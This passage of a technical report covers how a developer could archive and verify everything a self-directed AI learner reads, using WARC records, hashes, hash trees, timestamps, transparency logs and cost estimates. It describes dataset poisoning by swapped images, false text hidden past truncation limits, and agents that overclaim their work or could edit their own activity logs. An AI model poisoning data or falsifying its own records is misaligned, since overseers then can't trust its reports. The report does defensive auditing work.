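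| embassy.example/visa/fees | 2025-10-06T14:05:09Z | learner-00412.warc.gz | 412,730,118 | 460 |

An auditor's software looks up the URL and date, requests bytes 412,730,118 to 412,730,577 of that file, and unpacks them into the complete response record without having to read the rest of the file. Common Crawl's URL index for August is 0.20 tebibytes, about 0.24% of the size of the WARC files. It has one row per page, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, explains that users can search these rows with ordinary database queries.

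IIPC's *recording arbitrary duplicates 1.0* points out that archives typically have no index of record IDs or digests. It therefore recommends that a revisit record include the earlier record's URL and date, and the 2017 standard added fields for both. A learner's training log could also include each record's URL and date. If the log contains only record IDs, an index of URLs is little help to an auditor, and the developer needs another index to find the pages.

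The index is also separate from the WARC file, so a developer who hands over the pages could leave it out. *Announcing WACZ Format 1.0* (Kreymer and Dickson, 2021) describes a format that packs WARC files, their indexes and metadata into one zip file. For people who don't work with archives, Common Crawl's warc2zip tool turns WARC files into zip files that ordinary software can open.

### From the raw response to the model's input

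"What the learner read" can mean the server's response, the page as a browser displays it, the extracted text, or the text that finally reached the model. Common Crawl keeps only some of these:

| Version | Does Common Crawl keep it? | Where a developer could store it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw response | Yes, up to a size limit | Response record |
| Page in a browser, after scripts have run | No | Resource record with a screenshot or the final HTML |
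| Extracted text | Yes, from its own extractor | Conversion record |
| Text that reached the model | No | A further conversion record |

Common Crawl publishes its extracted text in separate WET files. A developer who uses a different extractor will get different text, so the WET text for a page may not match the text a model trained on, even if both came from the same response.

The last version in the table can differ most from the page. Suppose the embassy's page gives a fee of 60 euros and a reduced fee of 40 euros for children. The learner's fetching tool passes the page to a small language model, which replies "Visa fee: 40 euros", and the learner saves that reply in its memory. The response and the extracted text are both correct, so an auditor who had only those two would probably conclude that the learner had misread the page, when the tool had made the mistake.

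Agent developers shorten text because a long task can produce far more than a model can take in at once. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the common remedies. In some systems, the software around the model hides old tool results according to fixed rules, using sizes and ages that the model can't see. In others, the model learns to compress its own context. Xu and colleagues note that this second approach often discards evidence through summaries or deletion.

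VISTA shows a model a list of the items in its context, with the size and age of each. When the model moves a bulky item out, VISTA replaces it with a short summary and saves the exact text in a file that the model can reopen later. On a benchmark of 75 long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 38 with VISTA and 17 with a standard agent setup, so developers have a reason to keep full copies even if they never expect an audit.

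These files would help an auditor, but they don't replace snapshots of the pages. Xu and colleagues point out that a saved file shows what the model saw, and that the source may have been longer. If the fetching tool cut a page short, the file contains the short version. The model can also delete items permanently, so a learner's archive should be kept where the learner can't delete anything.

For an agent that learns by reinforcement learning, the shortened text also affects the training calculation. Xu and colleagues describe a version of their method that trains the model, computing each update from the text visible to the model when it produced each token, because using the full transcript would train a different policy (a different way of choosing actions). A developer who stored every page in full, but not the shortened inputs, could not repeat the update exactly.

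WARC can link all these versions. A conversion record can refer to another conversion record, so a summary can point to the extracted text, which points to the response. However, each record can have only one refers-to field, which holds only one ID. If the tool wrote one summary from three pages, the developer has to list the three response records somewhere else, such as in a metadata record about the summary.

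If a learner reads a page through an AI search service, its crawler never contacts the publisher. The target URI of the response record should therefore be the search service's address, because a record with the publisher's URL would describe a fetch that the learner never made.

### Scripts, clicks and logins

The HTML of the embassy's page might not contain the fee, because a script could request it from a second address and insert it into the page. A crawler that doesn't run scripts never makes the second request, so its WARC file lacks the fee. The file is still an accurate record of what the learner read if the learner's own software didn't run scripts either, but not if the learner read the page in a browser, where the fee would have appeared.

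A crawler that uses a browser can also store the second response and dozens of others for the same page. But the concurrent-to field links only the records from one retrieval of one URL, so it doesn't show that all these fetches belonged to the same page view. Metadata records can show this connection with a "via" field, which gives the address that led to each fetch.

To see the page again, an auditor needs replay software, which gives a browser the stored responses instead of live ones. Archive-It's *The stack* describes how this works for a single document or image. If scripts build the page, the browser has to run them again, and they may behave differently. For example, a script that uses the current time or a random number may request an address that the crawler never stored. It is safer to save the finished page during the visit. Under the standard, a resource record with an invented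 address can hold by-products of a crawl, and the finished HTML could go there.

Live scores and chat messages often arrive through a WebSocket instead of in an ordinary response. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the server can keep sending updates. The WARC standard defines response records only for HTTP and its encrypted form, HTTPS, so there is no agreed way to store a WebSocket stream in a response record.

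WARC has no record type for clicks, scrolling or typing. If a click sends a request, the crawler can store the request, but not the reason for it. If a click only opens a hidden part of a page that has already loaded, the file doesn't record it. For a learner that operates a browser, the developer would have to save the list of actions as metadata. Two searches submitted through a form may also go to the same URL with different words in the body of the request, and an index entry with only a URL and a date doesn't show which search is which.

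Logins create a security risk. The request record contains the cookies that the learner sent, and the IIPC's sample request includes a session cookie, which a site uses to recognise a visitor who has logged in. While the session lasts, anyone who obtains the file may be able to use the account. The developer can remove the cookie before storing the request, but should note the change because the record no longer matches what the learner sent. Common Crawl avoids the problem because its crawler doesn't log in to sites, according to PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. A learner that uses a newspaper subscription has to log in.

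### Pages that are too long

Crawlers usually stop downloading at some limit, partly because some addresses, such as radio streams, send data endlessly. Common Crawl cuts off content after 5 mebibytes (about 5.2 million bytes), up from 1 mebibyte before March 2025. The average page in the August 2026 crawl is about 185,000 bytes before compression, so the limit is about 28 times the average and affects mostly long documents.

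A record of an incomplete page should include a WARC-Truncated field, which gives the reason as length, time, a lost connection, or unspecified. The payload digest of an incomplete page covers only the part that the crawler kept, so it will differ from the digest of the complete page even if the two copies match up to the cut. Any limit on page length is set by the operator rather than the format, since a crawler can use continuation records to split a long document across several files.

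It matters which program cuts the page. If the crawler stops at 5 mebibytes and the learner reads only what the crawler downloaded, the snapshot lacks the rest of the page but still contains everything the learner read. If the learner reads the whole document and only the storage software cuts it, the end of the document can affect the model without appearing in the archive. An attacker who knew about such a limit could put false text after it. The developer can prevent this by cutting the page before it reaches the learner or the storage software, or by storing the whole page.

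### What the file cannot prove

The three embassy records are plain text that anyone could type. A developer who wanted to blame the embassy for the learner's mistake could write a response record with a fee of 40 euros, compute the correct digests and add an index entry, and the record would still follow the standard.

The WARC standard doesn't prevent editing, although Common Crawl, according to PPC Land, describes the format as immutable and says it can't edit published files without breaking their integrity. An edit that changes a record's length moves every later record in the file, so the old index stops working, and people who downloaded the original can see that the two files differ. This protects a public archive with many users, but a developer with the only copy can replace the file and its index together.

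The WARC standard sets no convention for storing the details of an HTTPS connection, such as the site's certificate, and storing them would not prove what the page said. The certificate helps the crawler confirm at the start of the connection that it has reached the right site. The crawler and the site then protect the data with secret keys that they share, so the crawler's operator could use the same keys to produce a false page that passes the same checks.

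The stored headers may not be the exact bytes from the network either. Newer versions of HTTP send headers in a compressed binary form, while the WARC standard describes them as lines of text, so the crawler has to translate them. This doesn't alter the body of the page, but an auditor also has to trust the developer's software to translate the headers correctly. The developer also controls the clock that supplies the date, so a false record written years later could be identical to one written on the day of the visit.

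## What does a content hash prove, and who has to hold it?

A developer can compute a snapshot's content hash when the page arrives and again years later from the stored copy. If the two hashes match, the copy is unchanged, provided that nobody could have replaced the first hash as well, which is harder to ensure than computing the hashes.

### What a match and a mismatch mean

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. This value, the file's hash, is usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is called cryptographic because nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same hash.

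Let *x* be the bytes a URL first returned, *x'* the bytes it returns later, and *H* the hash function. Whoever saw the first version records *h* = *H*(*x*), and a later visitor checks whether *H*(*x'*) = *h*. If so, the two versions are identical byte for byte. Both may still be wrong, because any page can be hashed, including a false page or an error page.

A hash mismatch shows that a page has changed, but not what changed. In the visa fee example, suppose the developer had kept the hash of the embassy's page but not the page. A year later, the page at that address has a different hash and lists a fee of 60 euros. The fee may have changed, or only the year in the footer. If only the fee had changed, the auditor could try 1 euro, 2 euros and so on until the hash matched, and would find that the old fee was 40 euros. But a real page has usually changed elsewhere too, and then guessing won't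 recover the old page from its hash.

The protection also depends on the hash function. Researchers can easily create two files with the same value under MD5, an older function, although they still can't feasibly create a file that matches one somebody else wrote. MD5 might therefore protect a photograph that an honest owner uploaded before losing the domain, but it would not protect against an owner who had prepared harmless and harmful versions together.

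### Hashes in image datasets

If a dataset's index includes a hash of each image, a download program can discard every image whose bytes differ from those the maintainer saw. This would stop the split-view attack, and Carlini and colleagues recommended it to the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study. Only two of the ten had cryptographic hashes beforehand. By the final version of the paper, six more had added them:

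| Datasets | Check in the index |
| --- | --- |
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes, from before the study |
| Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 hashes, added after the researchers' warning |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only |
| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC (all from 2023) | None |

There seems to be no newer survey of these datasets, so a user in 2026 has to check the current index for a hash column. LAION (2024) has since released Re-LAION-5B, an updated version of LAION-5B without the known links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Re-LAION-5B is still a list of links and text, so its users face the same question about every image they download.

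A published hash protects people only if a program checks it. PubFig and FaceScrub have no official download program, so people use third-party scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

Most people download the larger datasets with img2dataset, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to it for verifying SHA-256 hashes. The documentation of Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021) lists this check as off by default and suggests it for users who want to be "extra safe". The program computes a SHA-256 hash of each image as it arrives, but by default it then resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG. The recorded hash is therefore of a file that the user no longer has, and nobody can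 repeat the check later. A learner's developer would have the same problem if they hashed the raw response and kept only the extracted text.

A hash is also useless if it covers the wrong thing. One release of LAION-5B came with hashes of the text of each URL and caption, not of the image. Such a hash detects only changes to the index entry. If an entry pairs the address of a photograph with the caption "a red apple", an attacker can buy the domain and replace the photograph without changing the address or the caption, so the hash still matches. If a user can compute a hash from the index alone, it does not cover the image.

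A hash computed late protects whatever the server returned that day, including any image an attacker had already swapped. Nobody saved the original bytes of LAION-400M, so unless somebody hashed the images in 2021, the hashes its maintainers added later must come from a later download, by which time many of the images had changed.

### What exact matching costs

The SHA-256 check rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. To measure the loss, Carlini and colleagues took the first download of Conceptual Captions, from 2018, and compared it with the files at the same URLs in 2023:

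| | Images | Share of original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online with the original hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A user might understandably leave the hash check off. In 2023, requiring matching hashes would have discarded 62% of the images still online (1.8 million). Most of these had probably undergone a routine change, such as resizing or compression, since the researchers had found no attack on this dataset. Beaumont also warns in the documentation that some images that fail the check are still good.

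A perceptual hash is meant to tolerate such changes. A simple version shrinks a picture to 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Resizing the picture or compressing it slightly more will flip few of these bits, if any, so a program can accept a new file whose hash differs in only a few places.

An attacker can exploit the same tolerance. The hash function is public, so the attacker can adjust a harmful picture's pixels until its hash is close enough to the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. Text has a similar problem, because a measure loose enough to ignore a new menu on the embassy's page would probably also ignore a 4 in place of a 6.

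Neither kind of hash solves the problem for developers who have to download the content again, but they can avoid this by keeping the bytes from the first download. Anyone with the 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions can still train on all 3.3 million images, including the 400,000 that are no longer online, and can use exact hashes without losing any. A mismatch would then mean that something had gone wrong in storage rather than that a website had been redesigned.

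Publishing a dataset's images along with its index would have the same advantage, but cost, privacy and copyright usually prevent it. A self-directed learner's developer can train from a stored copy without publishing it, though keeping one raises some of the same problems.

### Why a replayed page may fail the check

Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, tested whether an archived page has the same hash every time, as an auditor might expect, since an archive is supposed to keep pages as they were. They used the pages from Aturban's study of archives that moved. They visited each page 39 times with an automated browser, each time computing one hash from the page's HTML, its images and other parts, and a few stable headers. They left out the banners that archives add and used the unmodified files where an archive offered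 them.

Even so, 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, and 16% produced a different hash on all 39 visits. About 40% had already changed by the second visit, only days after the first. None of this requires any tampering, and the researchers traced many of the differences to ordinary causes:

- A page from the US Fish and Wildlife Service contained a script that picked one of three banner pictures at random.
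- An image was missing from a page in the Internet Archive on 17 November 2017. The researchers' request prompted the archive to fetch it from the live web, so it was there the next day.
- Perma.cc used an outside service that disguised email addresses against spammers, with a different result each time.
- Archive.is referred to itself by several domain names, such as archive.li and archive.today, and used different ones in its links on different days.

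The typical page had 32 embedded files, and a change to any of them changed the hash of the whole page. If each file had a 1% chance of differing on a given visit, the page would have about a 27% chance of a new hash.

A constant hash did not guarantee a good copy either. WebCite supplied the largest group of pages that never changed, 587 of 1,920, mainly because it stored little or no JavaScript and reproduced pages poorly. Perma.cc's pages seemed perfectly stable for three visits in the summer of 2018, while the archive was returning an error message for all of them.

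Aturban and colleagues conclude that, on a large scale, an outsider may be unable to tell these differences from malicious editing. Ordinary hashes work on the stored files from which an archive rebuilds its pages, such as WARC files, because viewing a page does not change them. But large public archives rarely let visitors download these files, so the researchers had to test the pages as visitors see them.

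A learner's developer controls the stored files and can give them to an auditor. So the hashes should cover the WARC records, including the extracted text and the final input to the model, rather than a page rebuilt by replay software. If the learner read a page in a browser and the developer saved the finished HTML, that HTML needs a hash too. The auditor can still replay the page to see roughly how it looked, but shouldn't expect the replay to match a hash.

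### Keeping the hash away from the copy

In April 2018, the American television host Joy-Ann Reid and her lawyers claimed that someone had fabricated posts by tampering with her old blog or with the Internet Archive's copies of it. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019), in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, point out that the denial would have been stronger if an independent service could have confirmed that the copies were unchanged.

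The archive's own hashes would not have settled the dispute. An intruder who can edit a stored page can probably also edit the file of hashes next to it. After changing the page, they can replace the old hash with one that matches, and every check will succeed. A hash stored beside the copy is still useful for detecting damage from failing disks and interrupted transfers, which don't update the hash to match. To protect against tampering, a set of criteria for trustworthy digital archives recommends storing the hashes separately, so that one person is less likely to be able to alter both the copy and its hash.

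Aturban and colleagues propose spreading the hashes over several archives. For each archived page, a server creates a small file called a manifest, which contains the page's address and date, its hashes, and the exact commands that produced them. The server publishes the manifest at an address that includes the manifest's own hash, then asks other archives to copy it. To alter the page unnoticed, someone would also have to alter the manifests in all of those archives. If the server disappears, an auditor can still find the manifests in the archives.

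A manifest was about 2% of the size of the page it described, but sending one to each archive for every page is slow. Submitting a manifest to WebCite took 36 times as long as submitting it to archive.is. In a second version of the scheme, the server combines the hashes of many pages into one file. This reduces the number of files to submit, and it made verification 4.46 times as fast. Both versions compute their hashes from replayed pages, so the instability that the 2023 study measured affects both. A developer who has the original WARC records can avoid this problem.

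An archive mainly has to worry about intruders, while outsiders may suspect a developer of rewriting its own records after its learner makes an embarrassing mistake. Moving the hashes to another of the developer's machines protects them from an intruder who reaches only one machine, but addressing that suspicion requires someone outside the company to hold them.

### One hash for a million snapshots

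The outsider can hold a single hash instead of one for every page. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines any number of hashes into one, called the root. Software hashes each snapshot, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until one value is left.

Two-digit numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the hashes of four snapshots, A to D, are 27, 64, 15 and 88. We combine a pair by multiplying the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. For A and B, this gives 3 × 27 + 7 × 64 = 529, so the combined value is 29.

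```
              root 14
            /         \
        AB 29          CD 61
       /     \        /     \
    A 27    B 64   C 15    D 88
```

The developer gives the root, 14, to an outsider. A year later, an auditor wants to know whether snapshot A, the embassy's page, was among the four. The developer hands over the snapshot along with two numbers, 64 and 61, and their positions in the tree. The auditor hashes the snapshot to get 27, combines 27 with 64 to get 29, and combines 29 with 61 to get 14, which matches the root the outsider holds. The two extra numbers are called an inclusion proof.

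If the developer had altered the page, its hash might be 30 instead. The auditor would then get 38 at the next level and 41 at the root, and would reject the snapshot.

With a rule this simple, the developer could cheat by claiming B's hash was 77 instead of 64. Then 3 × 30 + 7 × 77 = 629, which gives 29 again, and the altered page would pass. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this with SHA-256.

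The proof grows by only one hash each time the number of snapshots doubles. For a million snapshots, it contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The auditor does not see any of the other pages, which helps if some are private or under copyright. However, somebody who received the hash of a very short or predictable page could discover its content by guessing, as with the visa fee. Adding a random number to each snapshot before hashing prevents this.

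Trees can also locate a change. Aturban and colleagues built one for each visit to an archived page, with separate branches for the headers and content of every file. When two roots differed, the researchers could follow the differing branches down to the file that caused the difference.

An inclusion proof shows that a snapshot is in the tree, but not that every page the learner read is there. A developer could leave out an awkward page before computing the root. Numbering the fetches in sequence would reveal the omission, as long as the developer doesn't control the numbering.

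### Timestamps, signatures and logs

A trusted timestamp is a statement from an outside service that a hash existed at a certain time. OriginStamp, for example, collects hashes from its users and combines each day's hashes into one. It turns the combined hash into a Bitcoin address and includes that address in a transaction. Bitcoin's record of transactions is public and very hard to rewrite, so the transaction's date shows that the hashes existed by then. The service receives only a hash, so users don't have to reveal their files.

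Such services usually accept a file, a text or a hash, but not a URL, so they can't confirm what a page contained. OriginStamp once ran a service that accepted URLs, but that service is no longer at its old address. Aturban and colleagues also cite Rosenthal's warning that a blockchain is secure only if many independent computers maintain it, which is not true of every blockchain.

In the visa fee example, the developer could have the root of each day's hash tree timestamped. If the root from 6 October 2025 covers the embassy's page with a fee of 40 euros, the developer cannot have invented that page a year later, after a traveller complained. But a timestamp only shows the latest time the record could have been created. It does not show that the fetch took place at the recorded hour, or at all.

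A timestamp also doesn't prevent cheating that is planned in advance. A developer could prepare one record with a fee of 40 euros and another with a fee of 60, have both timestamped on the same day, and later show the auditor whichever was more convenient.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved an exact record. The signer combines the record's hash with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The signature is useful if an independent archive holds the secret key. If the developer holds it, the signature prevents outsiders from passing off a forgery as the developer's, but the developer can still sign a rewritten record.

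A transparency log is a list that anyone can check for altered or missing entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. The log is a hash tree, and its operator publishes a new root as entries arrive. Suppose the log in the example above contained only A and B at noon, with a root of 29, and C and D were added by evening, when the root was 14. To show that the noon entries were still there, the operator would reveal the number 61. Anyone could then check that combining 29 with 61 gives 14. If the operator had altered A, the evening root would have been 41, and with a real hash function the operator could not find a number that combines with 29 to give 41.

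The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Each version would pass this test on its own. Auditors, journalists and other observers therefore have to compare the roots they have received.

Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for distributed datasets. Their hash check assumes an honest maintainer, but an intruder in the maintainer's systems could send one user a different index, with hashes that match poisoned images. If every index had to appear in a public log, that user could see that theirs was missing. Carlini and colleagues also suggest logging the download programs, since an altered program could skip the hash check.

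For a learner's records, the main difference between these methods is what a dishonest developer could still do:

| Method | What it adds | What the developer could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash beside the copy | Reveals accidental damage | Rewrite the copy and the hash together |
| Signature by the developer | Identifies who approved the record | Sign a rewritten record |
| Timestamp from outside | Shows that the record existed by a certain date | Stamp several versions and show only one |
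| Log that outsiders watch | Reveals altered, removed or competing entries | Enter a false record at the start, or leave a page out |

An observer can find competing entries in a log only if each entry shows which fetch it belongs to. A sequence number could identify the fetch without revealing the URL.

### Who should write the record

All these methods protect a record only after somebody has written it. If the learner's own software fetches the page, writes the snapshot and computes the hash, a fault in that software can produce a wrong record that passes every later check. An agent that can edit its own files could also leave out a page or describe a visit it never made.

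*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Kady, an AI research assistant that runs on a scientist's computer, where it reads files, executes commands and writes reports. Kady keeps a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, while a separate part of the application watches its actions and records them in an activity log. Kady has no tool for writing to this log. Each line gives the action, its inputs, the time, the model in use, and the files read or changed, with their SHA-256 hashes.

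The researchers' reason is that a record written by the agent would not be evidence about the agent. In their earlier benchmark, AI judges assessed the work of nine leading models. The models' most common failure was claiming more than their work supported, which the judges noted in 31.4% of assessments.

The log also labels each link between an action and a file by how certain it is. A link is "observed" when a tool names the file, or when the application compares the folder before and after a command and finds a change that no other action could have caused. If another action might have caused the change, the link is "inferred". A link that rests only on the model's statement is "declared", and the application never upgrades it. A learner's records could use the same labels. A page's arrival would be "observed" if the recorder detected it, but the learner's statement that it took a fact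 from that page would only be "declared".

Brueckner and colleagues report several gaps. The application detects changed files by their size or modification time, so it misses an edit that preserves both. It doesn't hash files over 512 megabytes, though it marks them as unhashed. Jobs on remote computers don't appear in the log. When Kady hands work to another agent, the application hashes the files only when it collects them, which may be some time after the agent wrote them.

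The separation is also weaker than it appears, because the log is a plain text file in the project folder and Kady's commands run with the user's permissions. Kady has no tool meant for editing the log, but the operating system would apparently not stop its commands from doing so. The paper's title describes the notebook as "hash-chained", which normally means that each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But a program that can rewrite the whole file can recompute the whole chain, so somebody else has to hold the latest hash.

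No one has independently tested the log yet. The researchers, who all work for the company that makes the assistant, compared the assistant's results with those of two rival products on 20 research tasks, but they note that this comparison did not measure the log.

The developer could put the recorder on a separate machine and make it the learner's only route to the web. When the learner requested a URL, the recorder would fetch the page, write the WARC records, compute the hashes, and only then pass on the bytes. This would also satisfy the single-fetch rule. The recorder would number each fetch and send a new root to an outside log every hour. The learner would have no account on that machine, so it could not edit the archive even if it tried to follow a malicious page's instructions to do so.

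This recorder would capture what reached the learner, but not what the learner did with it. The training program would have to log the hash of each text it used, so that an auditor could match the hash to the extracted text in the archive. The recorder would also have to handle the encryption itself to read pages from HTTPS sites, so it would have access to any passwords and cookies the learner sent.

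If the developer runs the recorder, outsiders still have to trust the developer not to feed it false pages. Timestamps and logs prove when a record existed, but they don't prove that the embassy's server sent the page. The encryption keys can't prove this either, because the crawler holds them too. If a log entry was made within an hour of the visit, the developer would have had to forge the page by then, long before anyone complained about the fee. An independent organisation running the recorder could testify to what it received, but a server that cloaks its pages might still have shown other visitors something else.

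## What does it cost to keep everything the learner read, and what limits keeping it?

Storing text is one of the cheapest parts of running a self-directed learner. At list prices, a developer can keep an average web page for a year for about a thousandth of a cent, far less than it costs to have even a cheap language model read it once. Images, video and fees beyond the basic storage price can make the archive expensive. Some pages also contain material that the law allows a developer to keep only for a limited time or not at all.

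### How the bill grows

Suppose a learner adds *g* gigabytes of snapshots a month, and storage costs *p* dollars per gigabyte per month. After *T* months the developer has *gT* gigabytes. The bill is *pg* in the first month, 2*pg* in the second, and so on, because the developer keeps paying for all the earlier pages. The total is

*pg*(1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *pgT*(*T* + 1)/2

and therefore grows roughly with the square of time. The formula assumes a constant price and a constant reading speed. It also charges each page for the whole month in which it arrived, which slightly overstates the cost.

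Pages in the August 2026 crawl that Paris and colleagues describe average about 43.6 kilobytes of compressed WARC data, a realistic size for estimating storage. At that size, a learner that reads a million pages a day would add 43.6 gigabytes a day. That is about 1,234 gibibytes (GiB) a month in the unit cloud companies bill by, which is about 1.07 gigabytes.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates that come to about $0.020 per GiB per month for ordinary storage and $0.0012 for archive storage, the cheapest class, meant for data that customers seldom read. Prices vary by region. With these rates, the formula gives:

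| Time | Stored | Ordinary storage, latest month | Ordinary storage, total | Archive storage, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 TiB | $25 | $25 | $1.50 |
| 1 year | 14.5 TiB | $296 | $1,925 | $116 |
| 5 years | 72.3 TiB | $1,481 | $45,200 | $2,710 |
| 10 years | 144.6 TiB | $2,960 | $179,000 | $10,750 |

The second five years cost about three times as much as the first five. If the learner read about 70 million pages a day, as many as Common Crawl collects, keeping them would cost about 70 times these amounts, or about $135,000 for the first year in ordinary storage.

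A time limit on storage changes how the total grows. If the developer deletes each snapshot after *R* months, the archive stops growing at *gR* gigabytes, and the total becomes

*pg*[*R*(*R* + 1)/2 + *R*(*T* − *R*)]

for any *T* of at least *R*. With a limit of 12 months, the developer in the example would never pay more than $296 a month, and five years would cost about $16,100 instead of $45,200. But a backdoor may go unnoticed for longer than a year, and by then the developer would have deleted the page that caused it.

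### Storing a page and having a model read it

Using a language model to read or vet pages costs money for each token. Common Crawl's extracted text averages about 3 kilobytes per page after compression and is larger uncompressed. If an average page has 2,000 tokens, a million pages have 2 billion tokens, while keeping their snapshots in ordinary storage costs $9.74 a year.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's strongest model at $10 per million input tokens, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, reports that the smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10. Anthropic charges $0.20 for repeated input to Claude Opus 5.5, which is 5% of the normal price, so the normal price must be $4.

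| Model | Price per million input tokens | Reading a million pages once | Years of ordinary storage for the same money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $20,000 | 2,050 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $8,000 | 820 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $4,000 | 410 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $200 | 21 |

These are public prices for input only, and discounts can reduce them considerably. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, for example, lists Opus 5 at half price for work that can wait. A developer with its own model and hardware might pay much less. The comparison also depends on page length, but even if the average page had only 500 tokens, reading it with the cheapest model in the table would cost as much as storing it for five years.

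Running GPT-6 Luna on a million pages a day would cost $73,000 a year, and storing the pages would add less than 3% to that in the first year. Cost is therefore a weak reason to discard the text pages the learner reads.

### Fees outside the storage price

Cloud companies also charge for each upload. Google charges $0.005 per thousand uploads to ordinary storage and $0.05 per thousand to archive storage. If the recorder uploaded a million pages a day as separate files, the uploads would cost about $152 a month in ordinary storage or $1,520 in archive storage. The archive upload cost would be a thousand times the first month's storage bill. If the recorder packed the pages into WARC files of about 1 gigabyte, as the IIPC recommends, it would upload about 44 files a day for less than a cent.

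Packing pages together also reduces billable storage in the two coldest storage classes on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Amazon S3* adds 40 kilobytes of billable data to every file in those classes for its name and index, so a web page stored separately would be billed at nearly twice its size.

Reading from cold storage also costs money. Google charges $0.05 per GiB to retrieve data from its archive class and nothing to retrieve it from its ordinary class. An auditor who wants one page pays a tiny fraction of a cent, but retrieving all of the first year's pages would cost about $740, over six times what the developer paid to store them that year. Storing a GiB in the archive class saves $0.0188 a month, so that class remains cheaper unless somebody reads the whole archive more often than about once every 2.7 months.

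If the auditor then downloaded the whole year's pages over the internet, Google would charge roughly another $1,730. The auditor could avoid this fee by searching the pages in the region where they are stored, because Google and AWS don't charge for moving data within a region. On AWS, such transfers are free even between different customers' accounts, so an outside auditor could work from an account the developer does not control.

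In the coldest AWS storage classes, the customer has to restore a file before reading it. AWS charges for the restoration and for storing a temporary copy at the ordinary rate. An auditor looking for one 44-kilobyte page would have to restore the entire 1-gigabyte WARC file that contains it. This is cheap for one page, but the charges add up if an investigation involves thousands of pages in different files.

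A developer also needs a second copy in case the first is lost. HackerNoon's *The Long Now of the Web* reports that the Internet Archive holds 99 petabytes of unique data and more than 212 petabytes including backups, or 2.1 times as much. Google charges about $0.026 per GiB per month for storage that spans several regions, plus $0.02 per GiB to copy new data between regions in the US or Europe. This would raise the first year's cost from $1,925 to about $2,800.

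Both copies would still belong to the same customer account, so an intruder who took over the account could delete both. A copy held by an independent organisation would protect against that and make it harder for the developer to rewrite the record. The recorder should send each file to both places as it writes it. Uploads over the internet are usually free, but sending a year's files out of the developer's cloud later would cost nearly as much as it had cost to store them.

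Checking the copies for damage is cheap by comparison. AWS charges $0.004 per GiB to recompute hashes, which would come to about $59 for the first year's pages. The developer would then compare the new hashes with those from the time of the fetch.

### Images, documents and video

The average of 43.6 kilobytes leaves out much of what a person sees on a page, because Common Crawl stores the HTML but not the images and scripts that a browser would load with it. Common Crawl also cuts off long documents, which can make a large difference for PDFs. Dual Lab's *PDF Trends 2026Q2* (2026) examined the 20.6 million PDFs in the June 2026 crawl, which totaled about 38 terabytes before any were cut off, or about 1.85 megabytes each on average. That is about 42 times the size of an average page in the August crawl.

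Common Crawl counts 2.10 billion pages in the June crawl, so PDFs were about 1% of the total. If a learner reads a similar mix, keeping complete PDFs would add at most 18 gigabytes a day to the 43.6 in the example. The actual increase would be smaller, because the average already includes the parts of PDFs that Common Crawl kept.

Dual Lab had to download the longer PDFs again from their original addresses. This makes little difference to a survey of document formats, but an auditor who filled gaps in a learner's archive this way could read text that the learner never received.

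A learner that looks at pages in a browser needs far more storage, since one page can have dozens of embedded files. Suppose a page is 3 megabytes, including its images, fonts and scripts. Storing a million page views a day would then cost about $133,000 in the first year and $3.1 million over five years in ordinary storage. In archive storage, the first year would cost about $8,000.

A developer would rarely have to store all of that, since pages on the same site share logos, fonts and scripts. The recorder can hash each file and save identical files only once. It must still log which files each page view used, because the site may change a shared script without changing its address.

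An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, as much space as 52,000 average pages. A learner that read only a transcript could keep the transcript and a hash of the video. But if the transcript contained a false statement and an auditor could no longer find the video, they could not tell whether the error came from the speaker or the transcription software.

### Saving space without losing evidence

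Compression gives the clearest measured saving in storage. The August crawl would take up 360 tebibytes uncompressed, about 4.2 times its compressed size. This compression is lossless, so an auditor can recover every original byte. The developer has to note whether each hash covers the compressed or the uncompressed data, or the auditor may mistake an intact file for an altered one. Software that shrinks images or removes "unnecessary" HTML also saves space, but it discards information that an auditor can't recover.

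The developer could also discard pages that the learner fetched but never ingested. In Graf and colleagues' test, about 5.5% of pages passed all the filters. If the learner's filters were similar, storing only those pages would reduce the first year's bill from $1,925 to about $106. But the auditor could no longer check whether the filters had wrongly discarded good pages. An agent can also act on a page that never becomes training text, for instance by following its links, so the auditor might need the discarded page to understand how the agent found a harmful one.

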